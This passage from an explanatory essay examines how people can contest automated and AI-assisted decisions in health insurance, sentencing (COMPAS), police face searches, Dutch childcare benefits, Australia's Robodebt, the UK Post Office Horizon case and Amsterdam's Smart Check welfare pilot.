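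So reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the system did not approve, or 58%. This isn't an error rate either, because the pilot requires a clinician to review every denial, and a request sent to a clinician hasn't yet been refused. Buijsman's insurer has a similar arrangement, in which AI approves the easy claims and leaves the rest to people, but here the company profits from refusals. EFF also compares the 84% with an approval rate above 92% in Medicare Advantage. The comparison is weak, since the government chose the pilot's services because it suspected waste, so more refusals are to be expected.

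The lawsuit has since produced more revealing evidence. According to EFF (2026), two of the companies denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one denied more than it approved. The companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. The government had presented quality scores as a safeguard against wrongful denials, yet a low score cuts a company's payment by only 5–10%. Nonalgorithmic reports that records released in October showed officials had sent compliance demands to four of the six companies without telling the public.

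Contracts, dates and counts of decisions were enough to expose the delays and the payment rules without anyone having to explain a model. But the records released by September revealed little about the AI systems themselves, so they don't show why a particular patient's request failed or whether the software treats some groups of patients worse than others.

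## Decisions by courts, police and benefit offices

Unlike a refused borrower, who can try another bank, a defendant can't choose another court, and a parent who needs childcare benefit can't apply to another government. The state can also enforce its decisions by locking people up or taking their money. Many of these decisions are pressing by the same tests as hiring, since nobody can give back a year in prison and few benefit claimants can afford a lawyer.

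Because the state has this power, courts required it to show people the case against them long before it used AI. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence that a judge had based partly on information the defence had never seen, because the defendant had had no chance to deny or explain it.

An error in a state decision may go uncorrected because the calculation is too complex to follow, because someone keeps the calculation secret, or because the institution ignores people who point out the error. Using a simpler model or disclosing the calculation does little to fix the last problem.

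### A secret score at sentencing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial system for predicting reoffending, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

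Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated how it weighed the factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he therefore couldn't check whether the court had respected his constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis had the same report as the judge, could check the 21 listed questions and answers about his criminal record, and could argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong.

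The court did limit how judges may use the scores:

- They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be.
- They may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision.
- They must give other reasons that support the sentence independently.
- The report must warn them that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies raise the question of racial bias. It must also say that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its makers didn't design it for sentencing.

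These limits are hard to apply. A score can add little if the other reasons must justify the sentence by themselves, and if it does change the sentence, the defendant can't find out whether it should have. The court considered scores more legitimate for other uses, such as identifying low-risk offenders for alternatives to prison.

The court also accepted the sentencing judge's later statement that the sentence would have been the same without the scores. The judge may have been right, but Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were just as sure that the position of the stockings hadn't influenced them, although it had. There is also little reason to expect a printed warning to change what judges do, since a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no effect on medical students.

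Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. Secrecy was the main obstacle in this case, but the court had also refused some help when, over Abrahamson's dissent, it turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief about the tool.

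### An error on question 19

The Wisconsin court assumed that people can protect themselves by checking the answers that go into a score. According to an article copied in the AI Incident Database, the parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, because of a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He checked the answers and found that an employee had answered "yes" to one of the survey questions when the right answer was "no".

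Because Rodríguez didn't know the weights, he couldn't tell whether the mistake had affected his score. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes how he found out. He had been in prison long enough to know men with similar backgrounds who were willing to show him their results. One man's answers matched his on everything except question 19, so Rodríguez could compare their results to show that the error mattered.

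Few prisoners could do this, and none should have to. The prison could have corrected the answer and run the assessment again, which would have shown the effect of the error without revealing the formula. A right to have the assessment rerun in this way would have given Rodríguez most of what he needed, and Northpointe would have given up very little secrecy.

### What outsiders could learn about COMPAS

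Outsiders learned a good deal about COMPAS without the formula, because they could compare its scores with what happened afterwards. Through a public records request, the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It then searched court and jail records for new offences within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending:

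| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe answered that a medium or high rating meant nearly the same thing for both groups, as the last row shows.

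Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these findings are two sides of the same arithmetic. In any group,

**false alarm rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × c**

where *p* is the share of the group who reoffend, *v* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *c* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. Suppose that a tool flags 60% of reoffenders in each of two groups, and that 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. If half of the first group reoffend, the false alarm rate is 1 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 40%. If 30% of the second group reoffend, it is 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 17%. The tool treats a flag as equally serious in both groups, but an innocent member of the first group is more than twice as likely to get one.

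As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool makes mistakes, its designers can't equalise everything in the table. They have to decide which kind of equality matters most, even if they publish the formula. The reoffending rates are also open to doubt, because they are based on charges rather than crimes. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, the data exaggerate how often black people reoffend.

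ProPublica published its data, so other researchers could check its work. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing mistake that had raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely affected the false alarm rates at the centre of the dispute.

Outsiders had much less success finding out why the scores differed. ProPublica estimated that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of similar age, sex, criminal record and later offending. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), Rudin, Wang and Coker think this estimate rests on a wrong assumption about age. Northpointe's documentation describes a score that falls by the same amount with each year of age, but the paper's reconstruction suggests that it falls faster among the young. Once they subtracted this age effect,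 the scores no longer necessarily depended on race.

Rudin and colleagues couldn't confirm their own reconstruction either, because they had none of the answers to 22 questions about work, education and drug use, and only Northpointe knew the true formula. They also found people with long criminal records and low scores, but couldn't tell whether typing errors, faulty records or the formula itself was responsible. Outcomes therefore showed which group bore more of the false alarms, but weren't enough to explain the difference or correct one person's score. The documentation describes a formula that mostly adds up weighted answers, so secrecy was a bigger obstacle to explaining it than the mathematics.

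### Police searches for a face

When police search for a face, software compares a photograph, called the probe, with a database of pictures such as mugshots. It returns a ranked list of people who look similar, and an officer decides whether to pursue any of them. Prosecutors seldom present the list at trial, and they argue that the defence therefore does not need it. Defendants may not know that a search took place. Biometric Update's *Fight over disclosure of FRT used by NJ cops* cites a Washington Post finding that American police have obscured their use of the technology.

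Francisco Arteaga became a suspect in an armed robbery in New Jersey after software named him as a possible match. His lawyer asked for 13 items, listed in the New Jersey Appellate Division's opinion (2023). They included the software's name, source code and error rates, every edited copy of the photograph, and the full list of candidates. The trial judge refused in May 2022. Thirteen months later, in June 2023, the appeal court ordered prosecutors to provide everything. According to EFF, it called the technology "novel and untested". By then, a judge had ordered Arteaga held in jail until his trial. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024) suggests in its title that the ruling achieved little.

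In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a case about forensic software that analyses DNA, the same appeal court had held that a defendant may see even trade secrets if a fair trial requires it. The side that wants secrecy must first show good cause. The defendant must then show a "particularized need", for instance through an expert's testimony. The judge can order the defence to keep the material confidential.

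In 2026 the state's highest court settled which rule applies to faces. Tybear Miles, whom prosecutors had charged with murder, had asked for the same 13 items as Arteaga. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026) rejected a fixed checklist and divided the information as follows:

| Information | Does the defence get it? |
|---|---|
| The software, its version, the database, the operator and key measures of performance | In most cases |
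| The probe photograph, any edits to it and the people whom the software matched | In most cases |
| Source code and other trade secrets | Only if the defendant shows a particular need |

The case shows how useful the basic information can be. An informant had given police the Instagram name of a man known as "Fat Daddy", and they searched with his profile picture. One search returned ten possible matches, with Miles eighth. In another, the first five results were all pictures of him. The state police said they had no record of any request in the case, so it was unclear who had run the searches. No witness had identified Miles as the gunman. His lawyer could use the first list, without any mathematics, to argue that police should have considered other people.

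Two experts who submitted briefs described problems that source code alone wouldn't reveal. Michael King, who studies biometrics, explained that police may set a low similarity threshold so that the software always fills its list. Gary Wells, a psychologist, pointed out that if the database has no photograph of the person police are looking for, everyone on the list is the wrong person. To discover either problem, the defence has to know the settings and the contents of the database.

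Miles's lawyer told the court he didn't know how helpful the source code would be. Arteaga's expert had wanted more, including the training data and the software's accuracy on the type of image police had used. That request makes sense when published error rates come from clear portraits and the police had a blurred still. The ruling doesn't rule out such a request, but a defendant who can't afford an expert will struggle to show that the information is needed. Courts outside New Jersey are free to decide differently.

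### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance from the tax office and pay part of the bill themselves. During the 2010s the tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of them as cheats. The errors built up in stages:

1. From 2013 a self-learning model gave applications a risk score. One of its factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.
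2. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official got no information about why the model had picked them.
3. If the official found a fault, such as a missing signature or a small unpaid part of the parents' share, the tax office could reclaim the benefit for the whole year.
4. The tax office accused many parents of intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.
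5. Parents who objected often couldn't learn what they had done wrong. If they went to court, the country's highest administrative judges upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

Parents could also enter this process without the model's involvement. A separate anti-fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they had used the same childcare agency.

The third stage was the main reason small mistakes led to financial ruin. Suppose that childcare costs €15,000 a year, the state pays 80% of it, and the parents pay €2,800 of the €3,000 they owe. Under a proportional rule, the state would cover 80% of the €14,800 actually paid, and the parents would repay €160. Under the all-or-nothing rule, parents in this position had to repay the full €12,000.

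In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of more than 200 families, and one of the office's own lawyers advised it to compensate them. Managers didn't act on her advice. Parents, their lawyers, journalists and two members of parliament worked for years before the scandal became impossible to ignore. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government and the tax office. The government resigned the next month. It had first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, but the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

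All three obstacles were present. The model was hard to understand, the tax office kept its reasons from parents, and managers ignored warnings. Explaining each score would have helped with an important part of the problem, because an official who saw "not a Dutch national" on the screen might have recognised discrimination. The Dutch Data Protection Authority recognised it after investigating, and fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021. But even with a perfectly fair and readable model, some parents would have reached step 3, where a €200 mistake could cost them €12,000.

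### Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that Vredenburgh discusses, had no complex model at all. It was supposed to recover overpaid benefits, and anyone can follow its central rule, called income averaging:

1. Take a person's income for the year from tax records.
2. Divide it by 26 to get an average for each fortnight.
3. Compare the average with the income the person reported while on benefits.
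4. If the average is higher and the person can't prove otherwise, treat the difference as undeclared income and demand the money back.

The rule works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. A campsite worker who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half averages A$1,000. She correctly reports no income during the 13 fortnights when she claims benefits, but the rule counts A$1,000 of unreported income in each. If the benefit is A$600 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (invented figures), her entitlement under the rule is only A$150 a fortnight. She gets a bill for 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

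The department had made the error, but it left the claimant to find the evidence. She could cancel the debt by producing her payslips, but the scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, so she might need payslips that were five or more years old.

The government had many opportunities to stop:

| When | Warning | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Internal legal advice that averaging did not fit the law | Started the scheme in 2015 |
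| End of 2016 | Heavy public criticism | Continued |
| From 2017 | Tribunal decisions against averaging | Continued |
| November 2019 | A Federal Court case over one woman's debt | Conceded the case and stopped relying on averaging alone |

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that several oversight agencies held inquiries while the Robodebt scheme was running. First-level tribunal decisions were not public, so the department could lose a case, cancel that person's debt and keep using the same method on everyone else.

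Official and press accounts of Robodebt differ on the number of victims. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected over A$750 million from 381,000 people, about A$2,000 each, and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Mothers told the commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

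The royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to the preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes had expected to learn how such a "patently unreliable methodology" could become government policy, but was more startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public. A sealed chapter recommended investigations of individuals. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that all the investigations were complete by the time the government released the chapter.

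An explainable model would not have been enough to prevent this, because averaging was already as explainable as a rule can be. As Vredenburgh points out, publicity about the method helped claimants. Published tribunal decisions would have helped more of them to appeal. But officials who could see both the rule and the legal advice continued using averaging for years, and stopped because of a court case that they expected to lose in public.

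### The presumption that computers work

The British Post Office's Horizon system was ordinary accounting software, not AI. It recorded sales in local branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. When it showed a cash shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible and often prosecuted. Mayer Brown (2025) writes that courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. The average rose from about eight convictions a year to more than fifty, which should have made someone suspect the new software before suspecting the people who used it.

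English law has made it hard to challenge computer evidence in court. Until 2000, anyone who relied on such evidence had to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports that Parliament repealed this requirement. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer works correctly unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

Because courts presumed that Horizon worked, a sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault before the Post Office had to prove otherwise reliable operation. The error records that could supply this evidence belonged to the Post Office and to Fujitsu, which had built the system. By contrast, the EU's new rules on defective products let a court presume a defect when the manufacturer withholds evidence. Many sub-postmasters also recalled the Post Office telling them that nobody else had reported a problem.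 When several hundred of them sued together, they could compare their experiences and obtain the records. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Parliament quashed convictions in bulk by an Act of May 2024.

The obstacles were secrecy and an institution that dismissed complaints, and a legal presumption about evidence protected both. In January 2025 the UK government opened a consultation, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), on changing that presumption. The consultation has closed, but the presumption apparently still stood in late 2026.

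If the old law simply returned, prosecutors would have to prove that every speed camera and breath-testing device worked, which the Ministry of Justice has warned could slow down cases. To avoid this, Probable Futures, a group of academics, responded to the consultation by proposing that the burden of proof fall on the prosecution and expert witnesses, with the level of scrutiny depending on the kind of technology: complex systems that deal in probabilities, partly automated systems, or regulated devices that follow fixed rules. For example, a facial recognition search would need much more proof than a breath-testing device with a current certificate, which would need little.

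### Amsterdam's open experiment

Amsterdam set out in 2021 to show that a city could use AI against welfare fraud without repeating such failures. Its system, Smart Check, picked out welfare applications for an employee to investigate. According to its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, where public bodies describe the algorithms they use, the model learned from past cases and used 15 pieces of data. The entry also summarises the city's own analysis of bias. The Digital Speaker's blog post *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* identifies the model as an "explainable boosting machine". Caruana and colleagues used the same type of readable model to predict deaths from pneumonia.

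None of the 15 factors was a sensitive one such as nationality, but tests showed that the first version wrongly singled out migrants and men. The city adjusted the training data to correct this and tried the new version on real applications, where it was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, in its description of an investigation of Smart Check by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city scrapped the system after finding it neither fair nor effective in the pilot.

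Being able to read the model was therefore not enough to reveal the bias, because its factors looked harmless. The city found the bias by comparing results for different groups, as ProPublica had done with COMPAS. The city could also examine and change the model, but it still couldn't make it fair. One likely reason is that the model was trained on earlier investigations. If employees had looked harder at some groups, they would have found more errors there, and the model would have learned to flag those groups more often.

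Openness did more to limit the damage. Amsterdam had announced the pilot as a trial whose results would decide whether to continue, so stopping was a normal outcome rather than an admission of guilt. When the journalists made a public records request, the city gave them several versions of the model and data on its assessments of real applicants. Other cities can now learn from a failure that Amsterdam could have kept secret. Outsiders needed several years to get the facts from the national governments of the Netherlands and Australia, and the demands for money continued during that time.

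The openness worked because officials were willing to act on what they found, which a register entry can't ensure. It also didn't prevent the pilot from wrongly selecting some people for investigation. Now that the pilot has ended, employees still have to choose whose applications to investigate, and Amsterdam can learn whether they choose more fairly than Smart Check did only by testing their choices in the same way.
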